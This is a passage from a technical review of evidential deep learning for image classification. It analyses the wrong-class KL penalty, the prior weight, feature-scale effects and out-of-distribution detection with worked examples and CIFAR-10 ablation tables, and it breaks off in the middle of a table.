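The penalty compares the uniform distribution with a masked copy of the predicted one, whose parameters $\tilde\alpha$ have the labelled class reset to 1. Sensoy and colleagues give the formula:

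$$\log\frac{\Gamma(\tilde S)}{\Gamma(K)\prod_k \Gamma(\tilde\alpha_k)} + \sum_k (\tilde\alpha_k-1)\bigl[\psi(\tilde\alpha_k)-\psi(\tilde S)\bigr].$$

Here $\tilde S$ is the sum of the masked parameters. The gamma function $\Gamma$ extends the factorial, with $\Gamma(n)=(n-1)!$ for positive whole numbers, and $\psi$ is the derivative of $\ln\Gamma$.

Suppose a network that classifies cats, dogs and horses is given a photograph labelled "cat" and outputs 10 units of evidence for "cat", 4 for "dog" and none for "horse". The parameters are $(11,5,1)$ and the masked parameters are $(1,5,1)$, which total 7. The fraction is $720/(2\times 24)=15$, and its logarithm is 2.71. Only "dog" contributes to the sum, with $4[\psi(5)-\psi(7)] = -4(\tfrac15+\tfrac16) = -1.47$. The penalty is $2.71-1.47=1.24$.

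This calculation doesn't use the 10 units for "cat", so the penalty would be 1.24 however many there were. If the label were "dog", the mask would remove the 4 units for "dog" and keep the 10 for "cat", giving masked parameters of $(11,1,1)$ and a penalty of 2.45.

The penalty grows slowly with the amount of evidence. If all the non-target evidence in this network is for one class, the penalty is 0.27 at one unit, 2.45 at ten and 6.58 at a hundred. The penalty also depends on how the evidence is spread. Four units for "dog" give a penalty of 1.24, but four units divided equally between "dog" and "horse" give 0.70, because the masked distribution is then closer to uniform. Adding one unit for "horse" to the four for "dog" also lowers the penalty, to 1.02, though it reaches zero only when all the non-target evidence is gone.

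Other methods penalise wrong-class evidence with different formulas. Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, train a classifier based on possibility theory, an alternative to probability for representing ignorance. Their penalty is the sum of the squares of the wrong classes' parameters. When the evidence for one wrong class rises from ten units to a hundred, this sum grows more than eightyfold, while the KL penalty nearly triples.

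### The stated aim and the actual minimum

The penalty is smallest when non-target evidence is zero on every training sample, including those the network already classifies correctly, as Chen and colleagues point out. This is because a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, which here requires every masked parameter to equal 1. Sensoy and colleagues wanted the penalty to remove all evidence only from samples that the network cannot classify correctly.

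Consider two photographs labelled "cat", each with 4 units of evidence for "dog" and none for "horse". The first has 100 units for "cat", so the network classifies it correctly with a projected probability of 94%. The second has none for "cat", so the network classifies it as a dog. The penalty is 1.24 for both, and it rises at the same rate, 0.27 per unit, as evidence for "dog" increases.

The expected squared error also pushes down the evidence for "dog", with a slope of about 0.075 on the misclassified photograph and 0.002 on the correctly classified one. At full weight, the penalty is therefore less than four times as strong as the squared error on the misclassified photograph, but about 140 times as strong on the correctly classified one, which is the kind of image that Sensoy and colleagues were not worried about.

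The penalty alone also cannot bring total evidence to zero, because its formula does not include evidence for the correct class. If a misclassified cat image has 30 units of evidence for "cat" and 40 for "dog", the penalty reaches its minimum when the evidence for "dog" falls to zero. The remaining 30 units give a correct classification with an uncertainty mass of 0.09.

Total evidence is close to zero when the network cannot tell which label applies, as with the blurred animals labelled half "cat" and half "dog". In the three-class network with a penalty weight of 1, the full loss on such images is lowest at about 0.25 units of evidence for each of the two classes. The uncertainty mass is then 0.86, which is roughly what Sensoy and colleagues intended.

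But this outcome makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. In the earlier three-class example, the uncertainty mass was 0.10 for the ambiguous animal and 0.75 for the house number. If training with the penalty raises the animal's uncertainty mass to 0.86, the animal looks less familiar than the house number. The 2018 aim treats conflicting evidence as if it were missing evidence, although telling the two apart was one of EDL's advantages over softmax.

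### The argument from shared features

Chen and colleagues start their argument by observing that classes share visual features. A poorly written "3" can look partly like an "8", and some cats look like dogs, so a network or a person could reasonably find some evidence for "8" in that "3" and some evidence for "dog" in those cats.

The penalty reaches its minimum only when the evidence for the wrong classes is zero, so it pushes the network to remove that evidence. Chen and colleagues expect this to have two harmful effects. The target class receives a larger share of the remaining evidence, which makes the network more confident in its answer. The network also loses information carried by the amount of evidence, such as how strongly an image resembles the other classes.

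Sensoy and colleagues had also started from the fact that classes can share features, such as the loop that appears in both zeros and some sixes. But they regarded the evidence for "zero" that the loop produces in a six as misleading, so the disagreement is about what evidence should represent.

If evidence for "8" measures how much an image looks like an 8, almost every 3 should receive some. EDL also interprets evidence as a count of observations, which means that evidence for "8" should reflect how often similar images turn out to be 8s. Under this second interpretation, features shared with another class justify evidence for that class only when the rest of the image leaves the answer uncertain. A badly written 3 should still receive some evidence for "8", because some similar images are 8s, but a clear 3 should receive almost none. Although a clear 3 has the same curves on its right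 side as an 8, its open left side distinguishes it.

The argument is therefore much stronger for ambiguous images than for clear ones. It is still an objection to the penalty, which pushes non-target evidence toward zero for both kinds of image.

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2023) had made a similar criticism in *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning*. Their examples include handwritten 4s that resemble 9s and a photograph that contains both a dog and a cat. They argue that evidence for both animals in the photograph should be high, but training with a single label penalises the evidence for one of them too heavily, so the network underestimates the total evidence.

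Their explanation concerned the squared error more than the KL penalty. Squared error treats mistakes on every class as equally informative, so they reweighted it to allow larger errors on classes that already have a lot of evidence. They kept a KL term whose reference distribution has a parameter of 1 for every wrong class. The shared-features argument therefore does not by itself show that the wrong-class penalty causes the problem. Showing that requires comparing networks trained with and without the penalty.

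### Evidence with and without the penalty

Chen and colleagues made this comparison on CIFAR-10 for standard EDL and for Re-EDL, their simplified version. Unlike R-EDL, Re-EDL also drops the wrong-class penalty, but the researchers restored it for this test. The evidence figures are averages per test image, and AUPR is an average over six unfamiliar datasets.

| Model | Target evidence | Non-target evidence | Target share | OOD evidence | Accuracy (%) | Mean OOD AUPR |
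|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL with penalty | 282.85 | 1.74 | 99.39% | 28.95 | 88.48 | 82.32 |
| EDL without penalty | 1,122.65 | 49.13 | 95.81% | 470.99 | 90.20 | 84.50 |
| Re-EDL with penalty | 69.80 | 0.61 | 99.13% | 9.52 | 90.09 | 83.73 |
| Re-EDL without penalty | 829.51 | 31.56 | 96.33% | 302.34 | 90.13 | 85.46 |

The two EDL rows are the cleaner comparison, because the two Re-EDL rows may differ in the constant added to each class's evidence as well as in the penalty. Chen and colleagues set this constant to 0.8 for Re-EDL on CIFAR-10, but the Re-EDL row with the penalty has the same accuracy and AUPR as their results for R-EDL, which originally used 0.1.

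As its formula implies, the penalty almost eliminates non-target evidence. The average is 28 times lower in EDL and 52 times lower in Re-EDL.

The figures also suggest that EDL comes fairly close to the 2018 aim on familiar images. With the penalty, it misclassifies 11.5% of the test images. Even if all the evidence for wrong classes fell on those images, they would average only 15 units of it. A misclassified image has less evidence for the right class than for the predicted one, so the total evidence on these images would average at most about 30 units, compared with 285 across all test images.

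In tests by Chen and colleagues, the penalty made little difference to how well EDL's uncertainty mass separated correct from incorrect classifications. The AUPR was 98.74 with the penalty and 98.78 without it.

### Why target evidence falls too

With the penalty, target evidence is four times lower in EDL and about twelve times lower in Re-EDL, even though the penalty does not apply to it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the rest of the loss, which compares probabilities with the label. With less evidence for the wrong classes, the network needs less evidence for the right one to reach the same probability.

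A rough calculation supports this explanation. In a ten-class EDL network, a projected probability of 95% requires about 1,100 units of target evidence when there are 49.13 units of non-target evidence, but only about 200 when there are 1.74. The measured averages, 1,123 and 283, are close to these values.

Removing the penalty made target evidence much larger in both of Chen and colleagues' comparisons. This is hard to reconcile with *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, which attributes "excessively strong evidence" to the penalty on the grounds that penalizing only the wrong classes leaves the network free to inflate evidence for the right one. The penalty does not cap target evidence, and on clearly labelled images the 2018 loss keeps rewarding more of it, but the comparisons do not support the claim that the penalty causes the excess.

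### Does a larger target share mean overconfidence?

Chen and colleagues interpret the increase in the target class's share of the evidence, from about 96% to over 99%, as a substantial increase in overconfidence. But the network's predicted probability also depends on the pseudo-observations that standard EDL adds, one per class, which affect the probability more when there is less evidence.

At the average amounts of evidence in the table, EDL's projected probability for the labelled class rises from 95.1% without the penalty to 96.4% with it. This is an increase of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the target share. Re-EDL's projected probability is 95.5% without the penalty. With the penalty, it is 90.0% if the constant is 0.8 and 97.9% if the constant is 0.1, so it is unclear whether the penalty raises or lowers the probability.

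The calibration results for R-EDL and Re-EDL are also mixed. Expected calibration error, which measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 3.5% for R-EDL with the penalty and 5.7% for Re-EDL without it. The Brier score, a squared-error measure of the predicted probabilities, was 18.2 for R-EDL and 15.0 for Re-EDL (lower is better). Neither result clearly shows that the penalty increases overconfidence on familiar images.

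The claim about lost information has better support. If the amount of evidence contains useful information beyond the class probabilities, uncertainty mass should detect unfamiliar inputs better than the top projected probability. In Re-EDL without the penalty, it does, with a mean AUPR of 85.5 compared with 84.4. On house numbers, the scores are 89.9 and 87.8.

This advantage disappears with the penalty. In R-EDL, as in standard EDL, the two scores give almost identical AUPR on every unfamiliar dataset, probably because nearly all the evidence is for one class. The ten outputs provide little more information about familiarity than a single number would.

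### Lower confidence and worse ranking

For the two EDL models, the average amounts of evidence on familiar and unfamiliar images correspond to these uncertainty masses:

| EDL model | Familiar images: average total evidence | Uncertainty mass at that average | Unfamiliar images: average total evidence | Uncertainty mass at that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With penalty | 284.59 | 0.034 | 28.95 | 0.257 |
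| Without penalty | 1,171.78 | 0.008 | 470.99 | 0.021 |

Mean AUPR for detecting unfamiliar inputs is 2.2 points lower with the penalty, even though the averages separate familiar from unfamiliar images more clearly. On average, familiar images have almost ten times as much evidence as unfamiliar ones with the penalty, and two and a half times as much without it. The gap in uncertainty mass at the average evidence is also larger with the penalty, at 0.22 compared with 0.01.

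The penalty's effect on AUPR also varies between datasets. With the penalty, AUPR is 5.7 points lower on house numbers and 4.7 points lower on photographs of places. It is 0.9 points higher on faces and 1.9 points higher on food, but these increases are small compared with the variation between training runs.

The uncertainty masses in the table are calculated from average evidence. By Jensen's inequality, the true average uncertainty mass can never be lower than the calculated value, but it can be much higher, because uncertainty mass falls steeply with the first units of evidence and more slowly afterwards. For example, if half of the unfamiliar images had no evidence and the other half had 57.9 units, the average evidence would still be 28.95. But the uncertainty masses would be 1 and 0.15, with an average of 0.57 instead of 0.257.

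There is also no reason to treat either 0.257 or 0.021 as the correct uncertainty for these images. Jürgens and colleagues argue that the penalties used in EDL mainly stabilise training and thereby impose an "uncertainty budget". The uncertainty values then depend on the penalty. An uncertainty mass of 0.257 is more cautious than 0.021 for a house number, but a classifier of animals and vehicles should arguably report a value near 1.

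AUPR depends on how individual images rank, so it can fall while the gap between averages grows. In an invented example with nearly the same averages, every familiar image has 1,172 units of evidence without the penalty and every unfamiliar image has 471. The ratio is only about 2.5, but any threshold between the two amounts separates the images perfectly.

Suppose that with the penalty, 80% of familiar images have 355 units of evidence and the other 20% have only 2, while every unfamiliar image has 29. The familiar images with 2 units rank below every unfamiliar image, so AUROC falls from 100% to 80%. The averages don't reveal this overlap, because the images with 355 units still keep the familiar average about ten times as high as the unfamiliar one.

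Chen and colleagues found signs of this pattern when they plotted uncertainty on CIFAR-10, images of house numbers, and CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. Standard EDL and R-EDL, which both use the penalty, assigned almost no confidence to many familiar images. Re-EDL largely avoided this. Chen and colleagues conclude that the penalty suppresses evidence too strongly, leaving some familiar images with too little.

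The plots rescale each set of uncertainty values to run from 0 to 1, so they show relative positions, not amounts of evidence. They also don't show which familiar images receive the least evidence. These are probably the ambiguous ones, because conflicting labels and the penalty together push their evidence towards zero. If so, the penalty would be harming OOD detection through the effect Sensoy and colleagues intended it to have.

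In standard EDL, the softplus function may also make it hard for later training to raise an image's logits once the penalty has pushed them all far below zero. At a logit of −5, softplus outputs only 0.0067 evidence, and its slope is about the same, so any gradient that would raise the evidence shrinks to less than 1% of its size before it reaches the logit. The image would then keep a high uncertainty mass even though the network had seen it, or many others like it, throughout training. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes this problem and adds a separate training signal for images whose labelled class has a negative logit.

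## How unfamiliar inputs come to receive evidence

The loss is computed only on training images, so neither the variance term nor the wrong-class penalty directly determines how much evidence the network assigns to an unfamiliar image, such as a house number. That evidence depends on how the network extrapolates.

The training data only loosely constrain the evidence a network assigns to unfamiliar inputs. In their one-variable experiment, which included inputs outside the training range, Jürgens and colleagues found that the networks' intervals differed substantially from the reference even with a penalty in the loss, especially where there were no data. The width of the intervals also depended heavily on the penalty's weight.

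### Large features give large evidence

The last layer of a classifier receives a list of numbers $h$, called features, which earlier layers have computed from the image. It usually turns them into logits with a linear formula:

$$f_k = w_k\cdot h + b_k = \lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta_k + b_k,$$

where $w_k$ and $b_k$ are learned weights and $\theta_k$ is the angle between $w_k$ and $h$. The angle reflects how well the pattern of features matches class $k$. The length $\lVert h\rVert$ reflects how strongly the features respond overall, for whatever reason. Because the formula multiplies the two, a poor match with large features can produce as much evidence as a good match with ordinary ones. With weights of length 1 and no bias, a cat with features of length 20 and a cosine of 0.9 gets a logit of 18. So does a house number with features of length 60 and a cosine of 0.3.

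Suppose an unfamiliar image produces the logits $(2,-1,-1)$. Softplus turns these into about 2.13, 0.31 and 0.31 units of evidence, so the uncertainty mass is 0.52 and the top projected probability is 0.54. Suppose a second image has the same pattern of features at ten times the strength. If the biases are zero, its logits are $(20,-10,-10)$, which give about 20 units of evidence for the first class and almost none for the others. The uncertainty mass falls to 0.13 and the top probability rises to 0.91, although the second image matches the class no better than the first.

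Both terms of the expected squared error can contribute to this mechanism. They reward more evidence on clearly labelled images, and the network can produce it by lengthening its weight or feature vectors, which also raises the evidence on many unfamiliar images. But if every logit grows by the same factor, the ranking of the images hardly changes. Such growth therefore mostly causes absolute overconfidence, and the variance term accounts for only a small part of it when the labels are clear and there are many classes.

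The wrong-class penalty changes which features count for and against each class. A network might have one feature that responds to cat-like shapes and another that responds to dog-like shapes, with values $(10,4)$ for a clear cat. If each class uses its own feature as its logit, this cat receives 4 units of evidence for "dog". The network can remove them by subtracting the other class's feature from each logit, which gives 6 for "cat" and −6 for "dog". A house number that triggers both features at strength 10 would receive 20 units of evidence in total before this change and about 1.4 after it.

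Cancellation like this may be one reason unfamiliar images received so much less evidence with the penalty in the CIFAR-10 experiments by Chen and colleagues. But it would not help distinguish the house number from a real animal with strong features of both species, because that animal's evidence would cancel too.

### Far from the training data

The theorem by Hein and colleagues concerns softmax, but most of its proof also applies to evidence. When an input is multiplied by a large enough factor $t$, each class's logit follows a straight line, $f_k = r_k t + a_k$, with a fixed rate $r_k$. Softmax confidence depends on the gaps between these lines, whereas evidence depends on whether each rate is positive or negative.

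If any rate is positive, the total evidence grows without limit and the uncertainty mass tends to 0, so the network becomes certain of its class probabilities, though not necessarily of one class. With rates of $(3,1,-2)$, the top projected probability tends to 0.75, because the second class has a quarter of the evidence. Uncertainty also falls more slowly than with softmax. At a hundred times the original logits of $(2,-1,-1)$, the uncertainty mass is still 0.015, whereas the top softmax probability is already close to 1 at ten times. An exponential evidence function would remove this difference in speed.

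If all the rates are negative, the two methods give opposite results. With rates of $(-1,-2,-2)$, softmax becomes certain of the first class, while softplus evidence vanishes for every class and the uncertainty mass tends to 1, as it should. Softplus evidence can therefore avoid the theorem's conclusion, but nothing in the standard loss makes all the rates negative in directions that the training data do not cover. The wrong-class penalty makes negative logits much more common on training images, which may help on other inputs, but it never lowers the labelled class's logit.

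In *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025) ran a toy experiment in which they trained a small evidential network on a million samples from two overlapping bell curves centred at −0.4 and 0.4. The network's evidence was highest near 0, where the samples were densest, and fell towards −6 and 6, whereas an ordinary classifier became more confident towards those values. But with a million samples, −6 and 6 are only just beyond the edge of the training data.

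Hein and colleagues also tested whether the bounds on pixel values prevent overconfidence on images. They scaled up the pixel values of random noise images until a softmax network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network and 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits. They then forced the pixel values back into the valid range. In all four ordinary networks they tested, more than 98% of these images still received over 95% confidence.

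Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, tested how input scaling affects networks that output Dirichlet distributions. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 with pixel values between 0 and 1, then showed them house numbers with values up to 255. When they ranked inputs by total strength, a small prior network (a relative of EDL that also learns from artificial outliers) had an AUPR of 17.76. Their data split implies 12,000 familiar images, and the usual test set contains 26,032 house numbers. With those counts, a random ranking would score about 32 and the lowest possible score is 17.76, so the network must have given practically every house number more evidence than every familiar image.

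### Blood cells and tissue

The images in that test were deliberately invalid, but *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* suggests that feature size also causes problems with real medical images. In its experiments, standard EDL trained on photographs of blood cells had an AUROC of 31.3% for distinguishing them from slides of bowel tissue and 15.3% for distinguishing them from abdominal scans. The second figure means that the model ranked a random scan as more familiar than a random blood cell about 85% of the time.

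To look for a cause, Tang and colleagues passed three images through a standard network and plotted the 512 features of each. The features of a CIFAR-10 photograph fell within a narrow range, while those of a blood-cell image and a bowel-tissue image had longer tails, with some very large values. Tang and colleagues think that differences in staining, artefacts from image acquisition and the complex structure of tissue may overstimulate the network's filters. A linear last layer would then turn the large features into large evidence.

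This is plausible, but three example images can't establish it. The blood-cell image also counts as familiar in the experiment that needs explaining. If familiar blood cells have long feature vectors too, length alone doesn't explain why unfamiliar scans outrank them. A better test would measure feature length and evidence for every familiar and unfamiliar image in the same trained network, then rescale all the features to the same length and check whether the ranking improves. The proposed last layer ignores feature length, but it also changes how the network learns.

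### When the two groups overlap

A threshold on uncertainty mass can separate familiar from unfamiliar images only if the network gives them different amounts of evidence. The scores below are invented examples for a ten-class network and five images of each kind. The last column shows what the uncertainty mass would be if all the evidence were ten times as large.

| Image | Evidence | Uncertainty mass | With ten times the evidence |
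|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 290 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Familiar | 190 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Unfamiliar | 115 | 0.08 | 0.009 |
| Familiar | 90 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Familiar | 40 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Unfamiliar | 30 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Unfamiliar | 15 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Familiar | 10 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Unfamiliar | 5 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Unfamiliar | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Accepting images with an uncertainty mass below 0.22 lets through four of the five familiar images and one of the five unfamiliar ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.06 rejects every unfamiliar image but also three familiar ones. Raising it to 0.6 accepts every familiar image but also three unfamiliar ones. No threshold classifies all ten images correctly, and the AUROC is 80%.

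Multiplying the evidence by ten leaves the AUROC at 80%, but the threshold of 0.22 now accepts four of the five unfamiliar images. Someone with examples of familiar and unfamiliar images could correct this by moving the threshold to about 0.025. The two groups would still overlap because of the unfamiliar image with 115 units of evidence and the familiar one with 10. Removing the overlap requires changing how the network assigns evidence to individual images.

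### Training on outliers

The most direct way to control evidence on unfamiliar inputs is to put some of them in the training loss. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, did this with the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl[D(p\mid\hat\alpha)\,\big\|\,D(p\mid\alpha)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl[D(p\mid 1,\dots,1)\,\big\|\,D(p\mid\alpha)\bigr].$$

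The first part of the loss pulls the output for a familiar image towards a narrow Dirichlet distribution $\hat\alpha$ around the labelled class. The second pulls the output for an outlier towards the flat distribution. Because an outlier has no correct class to mask, this part reaches zero only when there is no evidence for any class. The total strength of $\hat\alpha$ is fixed in advance (at 100 for CIFAR-10), so this loss, unlike the 2018 EDL objective, stops rewarding evidence at a finite amount.

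The outliers for the CIFAR-10 network came from CIFAR-100. AUROC was 98.5% against house numbers, which the network had not seen, compared with 90.8% for an ordinary classifier scored by entropy. It was 94.6% against a varied set of small object photographs, compared with 88.7% for the ordinary classifier. Classification error rose from 8.0% to 8.5%, and training took 100 epochs instead of 45.

The method also distinguished ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. When Malinin and Gales added strong noise to handwritten digits in both training and testing, an ordinary classifier's AUROC for detecting unfamiliar characters fell from 98.8% to 58.4%. The AUROC of a score based on the spread of the prior network's Dirichlet distribution fell only from 100% to 99.8%.

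Choosing the outliers is difficult. *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) points out that nobody has samples from the true distribution of unfamiliar inputs, so researchers usually substitute a different real dataset. According to *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), some EDL variants instead generate artificial outliers with a second network.

Detection depends heavily on which outliers are used in training. Charpentier and colleagues trained prior networks on handwritten digits using the loss from *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), which swaps the two distributions in the KL divergence. When the training outliers were random noise, the AUPR was 72.2 for detecting pictures of clothing and 53.8 for detecting Japanese characters. When the outliers were pictures of clothing, it rose to 100.0 for clothing but only to 78.1 for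 the characters.

Training ordinary softmax classifiers on noise has similarly uneven effects. Hein and colleagues replaced half of each CIFAR-10 training batch with blurred noise and trained the network to assign equal probability to every class on the noise. Average top confidence on images of house numbers fell from 80% to 33%, and AUROC rose from 85.0% to 97.8%. The training did not help on CIFAR-100, whose images resemble those in CIFAR-10. Confidence stayed at 76%, and AUROC fell slightly, from 85.6% to 85.0%.

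They also found that small, deliberately chosen changes to the noise could restore almost full confidence. Training on these altered images as well fixed this and raised the median enlargement factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3. Some factor still always produced that confidence, as the theorem predicts.

Hölle and colleagues use outliers differently, to find unknown objects in street scenes. They cut objects out of a general photograph collection and paste them into street images. A small evidential classifier then labels each location as known or unknown, using features from a large pretrained vision network whose weights stay fixed. Because outliers are a class with its own evidence, the classifier never learns to give them a flat distribution. The loss uses the marginal likelihood instead of squared error, so it has no separate variance term, but it keeps the wrong-class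 penalty.

Across five benchmarks, this detector wrongly flagged an average of 2.50% of known pixels when the threshold caught 95% of unknown ones. The same small network trained with ordinary cross-entropy flagged 4.41%. The gain was largest for boxes and other debris on roads, where the rate fell from 6.63% to 1.20%. These objects differ considerably from the pasted ones, so evidential training seems to have made the detector less dependent on the particular outliers used in training. The experiment changed the loss, the penalty and the output function together, so its results don't show which of them helped.

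A drawback of using a separate class for unknown objects is that a pixel unlike both the streets and the pasted objects may score lower than one that resembles a pasted object. The detector's score is the ratio of the Dirichlet parameters for "unknown" and "known", so a pixel with no evidence for either scores only 1.

### Tying evidence to density

Outliers can cover only part of what a network might encounter. The alternative is to make evidence fade with distance from the training data in every direction. Hein and colleagues proved that softmax confidence can fade this way. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on training points, so all the logits approach zero far from the data and the class probabilities become nearly equal. In EDL, softplus would still turn each zero logit into 0.69 units of evidence, so the uncertainty mass would level off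 at 0.59 for any number of classes.

Charpentier and colleagues build the fading into the evidence itself. Their Posterior Network maps each image to a short feature vector $z$ and estimates how densely the training images of each class surround that point. The evidence for class $c$ is

$$e_c = N_c\,P(z\mid c),$$

where $N_c$ is the number of training images in the class and $P(z\mid c)$ is the estimated density. The density comes from a normalising flow, a flexible model that reshapes a simple distribution while keeping its total at 1. Each class therefore has a fixed budget of $N_c$ units to spread over the whole feature space. Placing more of it around the training images leaves less for everywhere else, and far from them the evidence tends to zero. An unusually long feature vector would land in a sparse region and receive little evidence, where a linear last layer would give it a lot.

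This improved detection without any outliers in training. On a dataset of motor sensor readings, with two classes held out as unfamiliar, AUPR was 88.7, compared with 38.1 for a prior network trained on noise. Removing the flow cut AUPR to 31.2. On handwritten digits, AUPR was 97.2 against clothing and 94.6 against Japanese characters, and the model detected the images with unscaled pixel values perfectly.

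The results on CIFAR-10 were less clear. With a standard image network, the AUPR for detecting house numbers was 77.7, compared with 49.4 for a prior network. But that prior network used only noise as outliers and classified 65% of images correctly, compared with the 91.5% that Malinin and Gales achieved using CIFAR-100 as outliers, so the comparison doesn't show that density works better than well-chosen outliers. The top projected probability detected house numbers slightly better than total evidence did, with an AUPR of 80.2.

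The budget applies to the feature space, but an ordinary network still maps each image into that space. If it maps a house number into the middle of the cats, the house number receives the same evidence as a cat image. The amount of evidence also depends on the scale of the feature space. If 5,000 cat images fill a square with sides of 0.1, their density is 100 and each receives 500,000 units of evidence, a hundred times the number of images. The loss encourages the network to compress classes like this because it averages cross-entropy over the Dirichlet distribution, which still favors a narrow distribution. Only a small entropy term in the loss opposes this compression.

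The flow adds only 80 parameters per class, but it complicates training. Performance drops if the feature vector has too many dimensions. Adding the flow to an already trained network also works less well, with an AUPR of 71.8 on the sensor data.

Natural Posterior Network, a 2022 successor from the same research group, extends the approach to regression and counts. It fits one density to all the training features and predicts the class proportions separately. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* reports that its AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from house numbers was 86.2%, compared with 80.4% for standard EDL. For distinguishing blood cells from three unfamiliar datasets, its average AUROC was 64.8%, compared with 29.9% for standard EDL. It also classified CIFAR-10 and the blood cells more accurately, which may account for some of the improvement.

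*Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) uses feature density only at prediction time. The method fits Gaussian distributions to the features of a trained network, then combines the density at a new image's features with its logits before computing the Dirichlet parameters. This avoids training a flow, but the Gaussians must describe the features well.

Density estimates can also fail when unfamiliar images have features close to familiar ones, which is why Hölle and colleagues compare known pixels with outliers instead. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that standard EDL's detection scores could be read as density estimates in feature space, though they say this needs more research. Long feature vectors would be a good test of this reading, since they can have low density and still receive a lot of evidence.

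## Removing the two terms and what the experiments show

The direct test of both criticisms is to train the same network with and without each term and compare how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. Chen and colleagues ran such tests for two corrected versions of EDL. R-EDL removes the variance term, while Re-EDL removes both that term and the wrong-class penalty. Both versions also make the prior weight adjustable, which has its own effects.

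### The prior weight

Standard EDL adds 1 to the evidence for every class, so its prior weight equals the number of classes. Chen and colleagues point out that subjective logic doesn't require this value, and that it can produce strange predictions. Suppose a network with 100 classes outputs 100 units of evidence for one class and none for the others. The projected probability of that class is only $101/200$, or about 0.5, because the 1s added for the other 99 classes together count for almost as much as the evidence. In a two-class network, the same 100 units would give a probability of 0.99.

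For a general prior weight $W$, the projected probability is

$$\hat p_k = \frac{e_k + W/K}{\sum_j e_j + W}.$$

With $W=0$, only the proportions of evidence would matter, so one unit of evidence for a single class would give the same certainty as a thousand. As $W$ increases, the amount of evidence matters more. In the 100-class example, the probability falls from 0.99 at $W=1$ to 0.91 at $W=10$.

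The example is less damaging than it looks, because training determines how much evidence the network reports. Let $c=W/K$ be the constant added for each class. Dividing the numerator and denominator by $c$ gives

$$\hat p_k = \frac{e_k/c + 1}{\sum_j e_j/c + K}.$$

A network with constant $c$ therefore makes the same predictions as a standard network with $1/c$ times as much evidence, and its uncertainty mass, which becomes $W/S$, is also the same. A standard 100-class network can reach a probability of 0.99, but it needs about 10,000 units of evidence instead of 100.

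The prior weight therefore mostly sets the unit in which evidence is measured. It can still affect training. Softplus raises evidence by at most one unit per unit of logit, so a standard network needs much larger logits to reach the same confidence. The prior weight also changes the output when the logits carry no information. If every logit is zero, the uncertainty mass is 0.59 for $c=1$ but only 0.13 for $c=0.1$.

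### R-EDL and Re-EDL

For one training sample, R-EDL minimises

$$\sum_k (y_k-\hat p_k)^2 + \lambda_t\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl[D(p\mid \tilde\alpha)\,\big\|\,D(p\mid c,\dots,c)\bigr],\qquad \tilde\alpha = c\,y+(1-y)\odot\alpha.$$

The first part is the squared error of the mean, without the variance term. The second is the wrong-class penalty, adapted to the new constant $c$. It resets the labelled class's parameter to $c$ instead of 1 and compares the result with a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters all equal $c$, which is what the network outputs when it has no evidence. Re-EDL drops this penalty and minimises only the squared error.

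In any model that keeps the penalty, adapting it to a new prior weight $c$ also changes its strength. Suppose a ten-class network has evidence for a single wrong class. Lowering $c$ from 1 to 0.1 reduces the slope of the penalty from 0.44 to 0.09 at ten units of evidence, but raises it from 0.13 to about 2.5 at a tenth of a unit. The penalty therefore rises more slowly when there is a lot of wrong-class evidence and much faster when there is very little.

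Chen and colleagues chose $c$ from values between 0.1 and 1. For R-EDL on CIFAR-10 they used 0.1 because it gave the best classification accuracy on held-out familiar images. Detection was not very sensitive to the choice. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar dataset, AUPR was 87.7 at 0.1, peaked at 88.1 at 0.3 and fell to 87.0 at the standard value of 1. At 0.01, accuracy dropped to 83.1%, from about 90%.

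### Eight combinations on CIFAR-10

The most informative experiment covered all eight combinations of the three settings. Chen and colleagues trained VGG16, an image network with 16 layers of learned weights, on CIFAR-10 five times for each combination, for up to 200 epochs each time. They tested the models on six unfamiliar datasets: house numbers, CIFAR-100, German traffic signs, faces, places and food. They scored each image by its uncertainty mass and treated familiar images as the positive class.

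| Prior weight | Variance term | Wrong-class penalty | Mean OOD AUPR | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Kept | Kept | 82.32 ± 0.98 | 88.48 |
| Standard | Removed | Kept | 82.36 ± 1.43 | 88.25 |
| Standard | Kept | Removed | 84.50 ± 1.52 | 90.20 |
| Standard | Removed | Removed | 85.12 ± 0.82 | 90.19 |
| Adjusted | Kept | Kept | 83.75 ± 1.18 | 89.33 |
| Adjusted | Removed | Kept | 83.73 ± 1.07 | 90.09 |
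| Adjusted | Kept | Removed | 84.48 ± 1.77 | 90.25 |
| Adjusted | Removed | Removed | 85.46 ± 1.41 | 90.13 |

The first row is standard EDL, the sixth is R-EDL and the last is Re-EDL. Re-EDL's 85.46 is strong for a single network, since an ensemble of five ordinary networks reached 84.47 in the same tests and an ensemble of 25 reached 85.88.

Each setting has four pairs of rows that differ in that setting alone:

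| Change | With the other settings as in standard EDL | Other three pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the variance term | +0.04 | −0.02, +0.62, +0.98 | +0.41 |
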